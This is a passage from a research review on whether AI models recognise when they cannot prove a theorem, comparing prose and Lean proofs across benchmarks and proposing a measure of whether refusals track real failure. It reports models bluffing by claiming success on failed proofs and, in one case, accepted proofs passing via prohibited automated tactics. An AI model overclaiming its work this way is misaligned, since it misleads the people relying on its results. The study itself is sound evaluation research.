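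These results support the claim that reasoning training can weaken abstention, but they come from only two pairs of models. The automatic judge also disagreed with human labels on about 12% of a test sample. More importantly, a model that fails to detect a missing number in a word problem might still detect that it has no proof of a hard theorem.

### Where the contrast holds

The idea that models bluff on informal problems but give up on Lean proofs is based on results from different models and problems. The table lists the most relevant ones.

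| Model or system | When it fails in prose | When it fails in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Conceded in 2 of 24 USAMO attempts | Stopped in about 25% of IndiMathBench attempts, but apparently not in *FATE* |
| Other USAMO models | Almost always claimed success | Few separate counts |
| Recent OpenAI models | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro: no reported admission in 5 failures | GPT-5.4: placeholders or empty answers in 0.7% of failures |
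| Claude Opus 4.7 | No comparable count | Placeholders or empty answers in 26.9% of failures |
| Aletheia | No solution for 4 of 10 First Proof problems | Works only in prose |

The claim about informal problem solving is well supported for general-purpose reasoning models from early 2025 that answered without outside checking. It still holds for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in 2026, based on five failures. It does not hold for Aletheia, and OpenAI's experimental IMO model was an exception to it in at least two cases.

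The evidence that models give up in Lean is weaker. o3 apparently submitted failed code about three times as often as it gave up. GPT-5.4 almost always attempted a proof in Lean, so recent OpenAI models may behave much the same on formal and informal problems. Claude Opus 4.7 left many placeholders in Lean, but there is no similar count for its prose proofs, so we can't tell whether Lean was the reason.

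Aletheia and ProofCouncil suggest that checking a proof before submitting it matters more than the language of the proof. But checking cannot fully explain o3's behaviour on IndiMathBench, because o3 had a single turn and stopped before Lean checked anything.

A direct test would give one model the same problems in prose and in Lean, with matching instructions, and count how often it admits failure in each. Biyani and colleagues came closest with their prose trials of o3, but they did not report how often it declined.

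## How to tell self-knowledge from inability

Researchers have interpreted stops like o3's in at least three ways. Biyani and colleagues interpret o3's refusals as humility. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* suggests that a bare `sorry` could be a failure to follow instructions, a problem it describes as common in reasoning models. Klingner and colleagues conclude that Claude Opus 4.7 admits defeat more readily than other models, but their conclusion doesn't address whether it stops on the right theorems.

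All three interpretations could apply to the same refusal. The prompt asked o3 for complete Lean code, so its answer to the 2001 olympiad problem did not follow the instructions. o3 may also have been unable to prove the theorem, and it may have shown humility by stopping because its working indicated that it would fail. A student who leaves an exam question blank may likewise be unable to answer it and know this.

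A model that can tell when it will fail should stop more often on theorems it would fail to prove than on theorems it would prove. If a model stops because it missed an instruction, the rate should be about the same for both.

### Measuring whether stops track success

This prediction leads to a simple measure:

D = (share of stops among theorems the model would fail to prove) − (share of stops among theorems it would prove).

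D is 1 if the model stops on every theorem it would fail to prove and on none that it would prove. If the model stops at random, D averages 0, no matter how often it stops. Statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to judge medical tests.

The accuracy of the stops is a poor substitute for D because it depends mostly on how hard the theorems are. In the single-turn test, o3 stopped on about 78 of the 312 theorems and proved 1. Suppose all 78 stops were correct, meaning that o3 would have failed on each of those theorems. If o3 could prove only one of the 312, then 78 stops chosen at random would include at least 77 correct ones, and there would be a 75% chance that all 78 were correct. Even perfect accuracy would therefore not show that o3 has self-knowledge.

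D cannot settle the matter either. Under the same assumption, o3 stopped on 78 of the 311 theorems it would fail to prove (25%) and did not stop on the only theorem it could prove. One theorem is too few to estimate how often o3 stops on those it could prove. Even if it stopped on three quarters of them, it would still have had a 25% chance of attempting this one. Its true D could be 25 percentage points, zero or well below zero.

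The assumption is also untested, because Biyani and colleagues did not ask o3 to attempt the theorems it had declined. It might have been able to prove some of them.

Two other tests had enough successes for a better estimate. In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, o3 proved 68 of the 200 Turing-machine theorems in at least one of 16 attempts. Klingner and colleagues made 32 independent attempts at each theorem, so they could have checked whether Opus left more placeholders on theorems it rarely proved. Neither paper reports how often the model stopped on each theorem, but anyone with the logs could do the calculation without rerunning the models.

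### A test that could detect self-knowledge

A better test would have five steps:

1. Choose theorems that already have Lean proofs, so that a false statement cannot justify a stop.
2. Have the model attempt each theorem about 20 times with no option to decline, and keep a set on which it succeeds about half the time overall.
3. Run the same theorems another 20 times with an explicit option to decline.
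4. After every stop, require an attempt and check it in Lean.
5. In separate runs, ask the model for its probability of success before it starts.

The theorems should range from ones the model nearly always proves to ones it nearly always fails. If its chance were exactly half on every theorem, no choice between theorems could be better than any other. Let p be the chance of success on a theorem in step 2 and s the share of runs that stop on it in step 3. Summing over the theorems gives

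D = Σ s(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p) − Σ sp / Σ p.

If one theorem has p = 0.9 and s = 0.05 and another has p = 0.1 and s = 0.75, the first share is 0.68 and the second is 0.12, so D is 0.56. If p were 0.5 for both theorems, the shares would be equal and D would be 0 whatever the values of s.

This formula captures only differences between theorems. A model might also notice that a particular attempt has gone badly, even on a theorem it usually proves. Step 4 can detect this if the required attempt continues from where the model stopped. A fresh attempt would show only whether the theorem was too hard in general. The required attempt should also have the same token limit as the others, since extra tokens could make a justified stop look like a mistake.

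Some Lean systems already use instructions that could enforce step 4. In *h1*, one component summarizes progress for the prover. Its instructions forbid passing on conclusions such as "too hard" as facts, and tell it to record instead that this line of thought did not work. A test could use similar wording, though it might also produce more bluffs.

Without an explicit option to decline, a model could expect to fail and still submit a bad proof because it was following instructions. o3's prompt gave it no permitted way to stop. *Discover and Prove* (2026), which describes a Lean theorem-proving system, has suitable wording in its prompt for prose solutions. Under that prompt, a model that cannot find a complete solution must not guess or hide gaps, but should present significant partial results and state that its solution is incomplete.

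Asking for a probability in step 5 is hard because a reasoning model can solve the problem before it answers. Barkan, Black and Sourbut, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), addressed this on short coding tasks by setting the reasoning budget to zero. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 100 and forbids any work on the solution.

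Researchers can also test self-knowledge partway through a proof. *VERITAS* (2026), a Lean proof-search system, gives a model several partial proofs and prompts it to estimate the probability that each can be finished in a few more steps. Comparing those estimates with which proofs were finished would show whether the model recognizes a dead end.

Asking a model about more than its confidence may help. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of self-assessment and found that confidence was usually not the best predictor of failure. Ratings of effort added the most information beyond confidence.

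A model could get a high D by detecting that a theorem is hard for everyone, without any information about its own abilities. It could also get one by imitation, if it leaves `sorry` at steps that look like the ones humans leave open. One check is whether a model's stops predict its own failures better than those of a different model with similar skill. The study of failure risk includes a related check, in which Llama and Gemma models estimate the chance that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b will succeed.

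### Two invented models

Suppose two models each face 100 theorems and would prove 50 of them if required to try. When allowed to stop, each model stops on 44 theorems. The first model stops mostly on theorems it would fail to prove, and the second stops at random.

| | Discerning model | Random stopper |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on the 50 theorems it would fail to prove | 40 (80%) | 22 (44%) |
| Stops on the 50 theorems it would prove | 4 (8%) | 22 (44%) |
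| D | 72 points | 0 points |
| Correct stops | 40 of 44 (91%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Correct proofs among its attempts | 46 of 56 (82%) | 28 of 56 (50%) |

The required attempts distinguish these models, although a count of stops would not. The discerning model succeeds in only 4 of its 44 required attempts, while the random stopper succeeds in 22.

If both models kept their stopping rates on a set like IndiMathBench, where they could prove 1 theorem in 312, about 99.97% of the first model's stops and 99.7% of the second's would be correct, a difference that hardly any experiment could detect.

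One hundred theorems would be enough to tell these two models apart, but not to detect weak self-knowledge. With 50 theorems in each group, the random stopper's measured D could easily be 15 points above or below zero. Running the model on each theorem many times would reduce only part of this error, because attempts at the same theorem are not independent evidence about the model in general.

Counting only a model's mistaken claims misses the problems it could have solved but gave up on. For *ProofCouncil*, researchers who had contributed open problems reviewed the system's output. None of the 21 reviews reported that a claimed solution to the stated problem was false, though in two outputs the system had misinterpreted the problem. This is some evidence that the claimed solutions are reliable, but a system that stopped too easily could have an equally clean record, so the reviews don't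 show whether this one could have solved any of the problems on which it claimed no solution.

### Stated confidence on open problems

Stated confidence gives some indication of which problems a model will solve, but it is usually far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues ran the test closest to research mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each on August 12, 2026, then worked on them until September 1 with web search, numerical tools and parallel copies of itself.

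An audit removed problems that were already solved when the model made its forecasts and problems with faulty or ambiguous statements, leaving 87. The model's probabilities implied about 54 successes, but it settled 9. Khaitan and colleagues checked the solutions in Lean, although some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Mathlib lacks.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Settled | Success rate |
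|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Khaitan and colleagues separate bias from sensitivity. The model's bias, the gap between its stated and actual success, was very large. Its sensitivity, the ability to give higher probabilities to the problems it will solve, was moderate. They measured sensitivity with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, counting ties as half. The model scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

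Bias alone could make a model's stops useless. If ChatGPT 5.6 had declined every problem it rated below 50%, it would have declined none of these 87, and D would be 0. With a threshold of 70%, it would have stopped on 58 of the 78 failures and 3 of the 9 successes, giving a D of 41 points. At 75%, it would have stopped on 65 failures and 5 successes, and D would drop to 28 points. With only nine successes, D is too sensitive to small changes in the threshold to support strong conclusions.

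The nine are not fully independent either, because one argument settled two of the problems and another settled three. The test also doesn't cover problems that the model rated below 50%, because the model chose the list itself. Lean was used to check the results, but the forecasts were about the mathematics, so the forecasts don't show whether a model can predict its success at writing a Lean proof.

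### Decisions to accept or decline

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models use their forecasts when they decide what to attempt. The tasks were Python programming problems, which resemble Lean proofs in that a computer checks the result. A model received nine tasks in a row and could either attempt each one, earning $1 for a working solution and losing $1 for a failure, or decline it at no cost. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, and repeated the nine-task sequence 512 times.

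Every model overestimated its success, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the losses came from overconfidence. After failing at some tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, but its ability to rank tasks did not improve.

Declining more offers at random would have left the expected profit at zero. Sonnet 3.5 must therefore have had some useful information from the start, but used it only after it became more cautious. GPT-4.1 also saw its own failures, but it accepted nearly as many offers as before and roughly broke even.

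In Lean, two models with equal self-knowledge could therefore stop at very different rates. Opus's many placeholders and GPT-5.4's few could reflect different levels of caution, so they don't show which model is better at predicting failure.

Feedback did not reliably improve models' forecasts of their own success on longer tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on 500 software-repair tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and the reasoning models did no better than the others. A model that reacted like this in a multi-turn Lean test would probably keep going when it should stop. But the models were from 2025 or earlier, and software repair gives less exact feedback than Lean does.

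### Signals inside the model

A model can contain information about its likely failure and still not stop. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested four open reasoning models on competition problems with short answers. None of the models declined to answer any of the questions it failed. A system prompt encouraging them to abstain had no effect, although Kirichenko and colleagues had found that the prompt it was based on helped with unanswerable questions.

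The researchers then recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the last word of the question, before the model began to reason. A simple classifier trained on these numbers predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether the model would get the question right. When the team used the classifier to trigger a refusal, the models declined at least 96.9% of the questions they would have failed and lost at most 3.1 percentage points of accuracy.

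If every lost answer was a mistaken refusal, D rose from 0 to between 94 and 98 points. These values are probably too high, because the accuracy figures cover all the questions, apparently including the 80% used to train the classifier. Although the model contained the information in some form, it did not act on it; the researchers' classifier decided when to stop.

The information may also be less specific to the model than it seems. Zhang and colleagues mixed questions from contests of different difficulty, so a classifier could do well partly by recognizing the harder contests. They analyzed each contest separately to address this, but still warn that the signal may partly reflect question difficulty. Nearly all the failed attempts also ran past the token limit, so the classifier may have learned which questions need long answers.

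Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), found a much weaker signal in one of the same models, GPT-OSS-20B. They trained similar classifiers, called probes, and averaged the results over three sets of mathematics problems, so a probe could not benefit from recognizing which set a problem came from. The AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so the signal was still there in a more complicated form. A predictor that used only the words of the question scored 0.68 at low effort and 0.58 at high effort.

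Lugoloobi and colleagues also separated how hard a question is for people from how hard it is for the model. On questions from a US school contest, probes predicted how hard students found each question with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. The models therefore seem to represent what people find hard more clearly than what they can solve themselves. The probes for the model's own success still predicted its failures better than the student ratings did, which is evidence that these probes picked up some information specific to the model.

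*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this with a different control. It balanced problem difficulty and still found that probes could predict the outcome from the first few tokens of reasoning.

The best evidence linking such signals to written refusals comes from trivia questions. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues trained probes on models' internal activity to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Models that sometimes replied "I don't know" did so mainly when the probe also predicted failure. If o3's refusals followed a signal like this, they would count as self-knowledge. But according to Lugoloobi and colleagues, the method works much worse on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7. Outsiders also cannot probe o3, because OpenAI does not release its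 internal activity.

### Whether training can improve the choice of stops

Training can easily make a model stop more often, and the experiments on rewards for abstention allow a rough check of whether the model is also more likely to stop on problems it would have failed. When Jha and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics, the version with the lowest reward for "I don't know" answered almost everything and got about 27% of its answers right. If the other versions could have solved the same share of problems, D is about 33 points for the version that declined 44% of the problems, 18 points for the one that declined 81%, and 4 points for the one that declined 96%.

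These values are approximate because each version came from a separate training run and may have differed in ability. They suggest that with moderate rewards the model stopped more often on problems it would fail, and that larger rewards made it less selective. The version that declined 44% of problems stopped on about 53% of those it would fail and about 20% of those it could solve. For the version that declined 81%, these shares were about 86% and 68%.

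Training for accurate confidence has a similar weakness. The small model that learned to decline nearly everything under a standard confidence score would have a D near zero, even if its stated confidence matched its accuracy perfectly.

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) treats recognizing a defective problem and recognizing a model's own limits as separate skills. Its training method rewards models for detecting unsolvable problems, penalizes mistaken refusals and adjusts the confidence required on hard problems. Models did not learn to detect unsolvable problems unless the training data included some. Skill at spotting false statements would therefore be poor evidence that a model knows which true statements it can prove, so a test should report the two skills separately.

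### Humility as a description of behavior

Even a high D might not justify the word "humility". In a person, humility is a virtue that usually implies some concern for the truth or for not misleading others. A refusal shows only that the model produced a certain kind of text, which it could have learned to do without any such concern because wrong answers lost points in training. Descriptions that imply a weakness have the same problem, such as "admits defeat", the "lazy failure" in LeanCat and the "defeatism" in *h1*'s instructions.

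A behavioral definition is enough for deciding whether to trust a stop, because the decision depends on how often the model would have succeeded if it had continued, not on why it stopped. With the invented models above, another attempt after a stop would succeed 9% of the time for the discerning model and 50% of the time for the random stopper. It usually makes sense to try something else after the discerning model stops, but to ask the random stopper to try again.

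Engineers already evaluate some abstention rules this way. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to choose between a model's prose answers. The system trusts the Lean results only if formal proofs cover enough of the model's sampled solutions, and otherwise abstains. The researchers set this coverage threshold using error rates on separate data. Users can decide when to rely on the rule by looking at its error rate, even though the rule isn't a sign of humility.

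Under the behavioral definition, a result applies only to conditions like those of the test. o3's record doesn't support the word "humility", which suggests a general trait and would lead readers to expect o3 to admit failure in prose and under other prompts too. It rarely conceded at the 2025 USAMO and apparently wrote no refusals in the *FATE* tests. To justify the word, researchers would need to find that o3's stops track its failures across several subjects and prompts, in prose as well as in Lean.

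## Whether giving up in Lean shows a gap in mathematical ability

A model that gives up on a Lean proof may have no proof at all, or it may have a sound argument that it cannot write in a form Lean accepts. In most tests from 2025 and early 2026 that compare the two problems, models had far more trouble writing proofs in Lean than finding sound arguments. By late 2026, the strongest models no longer had trouble writing proofs in Lean on at least one graduate-level test, so whether giving up shows a gap in mathematical ability depends heavily on the model.

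### Finding an argument and writing it in Lean

Let m be the share of problems for which a model finds a correct argument, and w the share of those arguments that it turns into accepted Lean code. The model's success rate in Lean is then

L = m × w.

If a model solves 80% of problems in prose and 4% in Lean, then w, the share of its prose solutions that it turns into proofs Lean accepts, is 0.04/0.80, or 5%.

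This calculation assumes that Lean accepts a proof only when the model has a correct argument. Automated tactics can break that assumption. The tactic `bv_decide`, for example, passes a statement about fixed-length binary numbers to a SAT solver, a program that searches systematically for a counterexample. In one accepted proof printed in *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, the model stated a series of lemmas and then called `bv_decide`, which finished the proof without using any of them. The paper describes such tactics as prohibited, but evidently they still got through. If Lean also accepts a share a of the attempts in which the model has no correct argument, the formula becomes

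L = m × w + (1 − m) × a.

With a = 10%, automation supplies half of the 4%, and w is only 2.5%.

A lenient prose grader causes the opposite error. If only 50 of the 80 prose proofs were correct, w would be 8%, ignoring automation. Most of the tests below also allow one attempt in prose but 32 or 64 in Lean, so dividing the Lean score by the prose score makes a model look better at writing Lean than it is on a single try.

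The formula also separates failures by cause. In the original example, the model fails on 96 of 100 problems in Lean. It has no argument for 20 of them. For the other 76, about four fifths of the failures, it has an argument but fails to write it in Lean.

Refusals can have a different mix of causes from failures in general, because a model may stop more readily when it has no idea how to proceed. Suppose it stops on 60% of the 20 problems for which it has no argument and on 10% of the 76 for which it has one. It then stops about 20 times, about 12 of them because of missing mathematics. We can therefore infer from a large formal-informal gap why a model usually fails, but not why it refuses. No published test has separated missing mathematics from difficulty with Lean as causes of refusals.

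### Correct prose followed by failed Lean

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the widest gaps. The benchmark has 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks (Level I) and half from PhD qualifying exams (Level II). Human experts wrote the Lean statements, and three others checked each one by translating it back into ordinary mathematics. Three open models made 32 attempts to prove each theorem in Lean and also wrote one prose proof, which GPT-5.5 graded as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table compares the number of prose proofs that got full marks with the number of theorems each model proved in at least one Lean attempt.

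| Model | Level I, prose | Level I, Lean | Level II, prose | Level II, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

GLM-5.1 produced two accepted proofs in 3,200 Level I attempts, both of the same theorem, for a success rate of 0.06% per attempt. Its w is therefore about 0.07%. The language model that graded the prose proofs may have accepted some wrong ones, but this can't explain the gap, because w would still be below 0.2% even if half of the 90 prose proofs were wrong.

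GLM-5.1 was the best of the three models in prose but not in Lean. DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote fewer correct prose proofs, did better in Lean, succeeding in about 67 of its 3,200 Level I attempts. Nemotron 3 Nano, which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, had almost the same Lean success rate as DeepSeek-V3.2. Pu and colleagues note that its training included many Lean proofs. This practice probably explains its Lean results, since Nemotron is unlikely to be better than GLM-5.1 at analysis, although the team did not test Nemotron on prose proofs.

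The comparison leaves out the strongest models. GPT-5.5 had the best Lean scores, 16% and 5% with eight attempts per theorem, but the team used it only as the grader in the prose test. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had no prose test. In a sample of Gemini's failed Level II proofs, 80 were incomplete, which could mean that it either left `sorry` or left a goal open without marking it. Pu and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to leave harder proofs unfinished. Without a prose score, we can't tell whether Gemini had complete arguments for these theorems.

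*FATE* has more reliable grading because mathematicians, rather than a model, judged the arguments. It also compares prose and Lean within a single attempt. When asked for a Lean proof, DeepSeek-R1 and the specialized provers worked out a full proof in prose before translating it. The mathematicians graded this prose for one attempt at each of 100 graduate-level problems and 100 problems at or above PhD qualifying exam level. The Lean columns show the share of theorems proved in at least one of 64 attempts.

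| Model | Graduate level, prose | Graduate level, Lean | PhD exam level, prose | PhD exam level, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

PhD students and postdocs in algebra had two and a half hours for five problems. They solved 73% of the graduate-level problems they were given and 21% of the harder ones. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well in prose but never produced an accepted Lean proof on either set.

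The experts then examined the Lean code from the 71 attempts in which DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct graduate-level argument. In 70 of them it invented or misused something from Mathlib, and in 70 it made mistakes with Lean's syntax, types or proof structure. In 63 it also altered the opening lines of the file, such as the list of imported libraries. In none did the Lean proof depart from the argument in prose. Because these failures came from errors in writing Lean, refusals on the same 71 theorems would not have been evidence about DeepSeek-R1's ability in algebra.

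w depends on the problems as well as the model. On FATE's textbook exercises, DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct prose proofs 94.7% of the time and proved 34.7% of the theorems in Lean within 64 attempts. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a w of about 37%. On the harder sets, w was zero. Harder theorems usually need longer proofs and less common parts of the library, and 38% of the problems in the hardest set use definitions that Mathlib lacks.

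DeepSeek-Prover-V2 comes from the same base model as DeepSeek-R1 but has had special training in Lean. It proved three graduate-level theorems where DeepSeek-R1 proved none, but 61 of its 100 graded attempts had no correct argument, about twice DeepSeek-R1's 29. After it failed, its output sometimes included doubts about whether the problem was stated correctly. The FATE team treats this as a fault, though it could look like insight if the model had found that the theorem was false.

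### When the Lean task affects the mathematics

So far we have assumed that m is the same whether the model writes prose or Lean. An experiment in *FATE* suggests that it may not be. The team gave DeepSeek-R1 the 100 hardest problems under different instructions. The model found a correct argument for 43% of them when it saw only the prose problem and had to write prose. This fell to 39% when it also saw the Lean statement, and to 33% when it had to produce a Lean proof. Telling the model to write out the mathematics before the Lean code did not help (32%).

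The fall from 43 to 33 problems could partly be chance, since each problem was attempted only once. If the effect is real, a model working in Lean can miss an idea that it would have found in prose. In that case, o3 could have been missing an idea, as it wrote in its refusal, and the formal task could still have been to blame, as Biyani and colleagues suspect.

Writing Lean can also improve the mathematics. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 missed some elements when counting a group. It found the error while trying to express the count in Lean and corrected the argument. In other cases it abandoned a valid prose proof because the proof would be hard to formalize, and looked for another. The two steps are therefore less separate than the formula implies, though *FATE* describes such cases as few.

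### Choosing the right lemma without completing the proof

To turn an idea into valid code, a model also has to put many small steps in the right order. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* tested this with its equations on 32-bit numbers. A program generated a full proof of each equation from a library of lemmas. The team split the proofs of ten equations into 356 steps (the text once says 365) and asked models to choose the right lemma for each.

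OpenAI's o4-mini chose correctly in 352 of the 356 steps, or 98.9%. Given 16 attempts to prove each whole equation, it succeeded on 2 of 100 with the lemma library and 4 of 100 without it.

Wrong choices of lemma can't account for so many failures. The ten proofs averaged about 36 steps, and if o4-mini's errors were independent, it would choose all 36 lemmas correctly about 67% of the time.

But the step test supplies much of the proof. Each step shows the expression before and after the change, so the model only has to find the lemma that connects them. In a full proof, it must also decide what to change next and what form to aim for, which is part of finding the argument. Missing plans and faulty Lean therefore both contribute to the gap between 98.9% and 2–4%, and the test does not show how much each contributes.

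The step scores look even less informative for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It chose the right lemma in only 258 steps (72%), which would give it about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting 36 in a row. Yet it proved 12 of the 100 equations with the library, so it must have used some other method, perhaps shorter proofs or automated tactics. It proved none without the library, so it still depended on the lemmas somehow.

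### Correct answers are not correct proofs

Some reported gaps compare Lean proofs with final answers, which are easier to get right than a proof. *Discover and Prove* contrasts more than 80% accuracy for language models with less than 10% for formal provers on Putnam competition problems. The higher figure counts correct final answers, and nobody graded the arguments behind them. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, with up to 30 rounds of checking and correction, gave the right answer to 293 of the 340 problems that ask for one (86%). Without those rounds, it got 265 (78%).

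The lower figure also comes from a different model. GPT-OSS-120B found an answer and put it into the Lean statement, and Goedel-Prover-V2 then tried to prove the result. Goedel-Prover-V2 received the answer but not the reasoning, and proved 19 of the 340 theorems (5.6%). Including the problems that ask only for a proof, it proved 36 of 660. Dividing 5.6% by 86% gives 6.5%, but this is not w for either model.

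The study shows that finding the answers was not the main obstacle. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 43 of the 660 theorems when the statements already contained the correct answers, and 36 when GPT-OSS-120B had to find them. On a harder set of 70 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-OSS-120B found 43 of the answers, but Goedel-Prover-V2 proved none of the theorems.

Using GPT-OSS-120B for both jobs would probably not have helped. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, it proved only 2 of the 100 undergraduate theorems in Lean, with 32 attempts at each.

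*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) compares answers and proofs from the same models. The benchmark has 321 problems from 13 areas of mathematics, 298 of them with Lean statements. The team also wrote a version of some problems that requires a value or expression instead of a proof, and, for most problems, a multiple-choice question about which theorem or method would be most useful.

| Model | Correct answers | Right theorem or method chosen | Theorems proved in Lean |
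|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 82.9% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.0% | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 4.9% | 21.2% | 10.6% |

The answer and Lean columns cover different sets of problems. The answer scores are consistent with a total of 81 questions, and the Lean scores with a total of 320 theorems, although only 298 of those have Lean statements. Using 298 as the denominator would make GPT-5.4's Lean score 11.4%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

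The formula fails badly for Goedel-Prover-SFT, an earlier Goedel model. Dividing its Lean score by its answer score gives an impossible w of 217%. It apparently got 4 of the 81 answers right, and its multiple-choice score is about what guessing among five options would give. Yet it proved as many theorems in Lean as GPT-5.4. It had learned patterns of Lean proof in training that it could use without being able to discuss the mathematics in prose. For a model like this, a poor prose score is no evidence about why it stopped in Lean.

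### Failures that are at least partly mathematical

LeanCat, the set of category-theory problems, provides direct evidence of mathematical failure. Xu and colleagues read through failed proofs and found five main types of error. One was "math failure", in which the strategy is wrong and no correction to the Lean code could fix the proof. In one case, the model had to show that something with a certain property exists and tried to use the empty category as its example, which made the goal false.

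They do not report how many failures were of this type, and they consider finding the right parts of Mathlib a bigger obstacle than logical reasoning. An experiment partly supports this. Gemini 3 Pro proved 8% of the problems with four independent attempts, 12% when it could revise its proof up to four times using error messages, and 20% when it could also search Mathlib. Even with search, 80% of the problems remained unproved, and none of the five models tested proved more than one of the 40 hardest. Limited mathematical ability may explain some of those failures, but the experiment can't show how many, because Mathlib lacks some of the lemmas that the hardest problems need.

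Feedback made a larger difference in applied mathematics. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 778 textbook exercises on optimization and numerical methods. The tested models solved 70.0% to 83.8% in prose on one attempt. In Lean, with 32 attempts and no feedback, scores ranged from 2.3% for Kimi K2.6 to 19.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Lean test is somewhat stricter because some exercises contain several theorems, and a model had to prove all of them to get credit.

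GPT-5.4 proved 11.7% of the theorems without feedback and 44.0% when it could use Lean's error messages and search tools. Its Lean score as a share of its prose score rose from about 15% to between 52% and 63%. Most of the theorems that it proved only with feedback were probably already within its mathematical ability, because the tools did not supply proofs. However, with feedback it also used about 2 million tokens per exercise, at least 2.8 times as many as the models without feedback, and could have spent some of them on the mathematics.

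Long and colleagues also labeled the causes of failure, allowing several labels per failed proof. Among the models without feedback, 72.6% of failures involved the library and 71.5% involved breaking the proof into parts or managing a long argument. They then examined two proof systems, M2F and Aristotle, which work with Lean's feedback for up to eight hours. On a sample of 200 exercises, M2F solved 71.5% and Aristotle solved 62.5%. Library problems appeared in only 54.4% of M2F's remaining failures and 50.7% of Aristotle's, but problems with breaking up the proof or managing a long argument still appeared in 68.4% and 69.3%.

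Better tools therefore seem to solve library problems more readily than planning problems. It is unclear whether the planning problems are mathematical. The planning label covers failed proof plans, which may reflect a missing idea, but also unfinished chains of lemmas, which may only reflect a lack of time. No label covers wrong arguments, so the figures can't show how often faulty mathematics caused the failure.

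A more direct test for missing ideas is to supply them. Yuan and colleagues gave four models the correct answer to the multiple-choice question as a hint, then asked for a Lean proof. The hints helped DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that on some theorems these two had not found the right approach, or had considered it but not pursued it. DeepSeek-R1 had plenty of room to benefit, since it chose the right theorem or method only about half the time in the multiple-choice test. However, a theorem's name can also help a model recall related material from Mathlib, so some of the improvement may not come from the mathematical idea.

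The same hints substantially lowered the scores of two Goedel provers. The hints can't have removed mathematical knowledge the provers already had, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that prose guidance interferes with the formal patterns these models have learned. A specialized prover that fails after receiving the key idea may therefore have been confused by the hint.

Their results with agents also suggest that some mathematical gaps remain after the Lean errors are gone. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, proved 21 theorems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove without it. Most of the agents' successful proofs were short, and only seven of Codex's built a chain of three or more intermediate results. In a separate experiment, models could revise their proofs over up to three turns. Error messages mostly helped them fix local mistakes in the code, after which unproved goals and misapplied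 theorems made up more of the failures. A misapplied theorem can be a mathematical error or a misreading of the theorem's Lean version, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### ProofBench from March to October 2026

The evidence that models can't write Lean is quickly becoming outdated. In a March 2026 paper by Ravi and colleagues, the best model proved 33.5% of 200 advanced undergraduate and graduate-level problems. By late October, three Claude models and AlephProver had proved all 100 problems in version 1.1 of the successor benchmark, ProofBench.

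The two versions use different problems, so the rise from 33.5% to 100% does not measure progress. The October result is still informative by itself, because the models receive no prose proof. To score 100%, they had to find a proof of every theorem and write it in Lean. Automated tactics or existing library results may have settled a few of the problems, but they are unlikely to explain success on all 100. On this set, the three Claude models had no gap in either mathematics or Lean.

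Many other models remained far below them, including DeepSeek V4 and Inkling, which often submitted nothing. The gap between formal and informal problem solving therefore did not disappear for language models in general.

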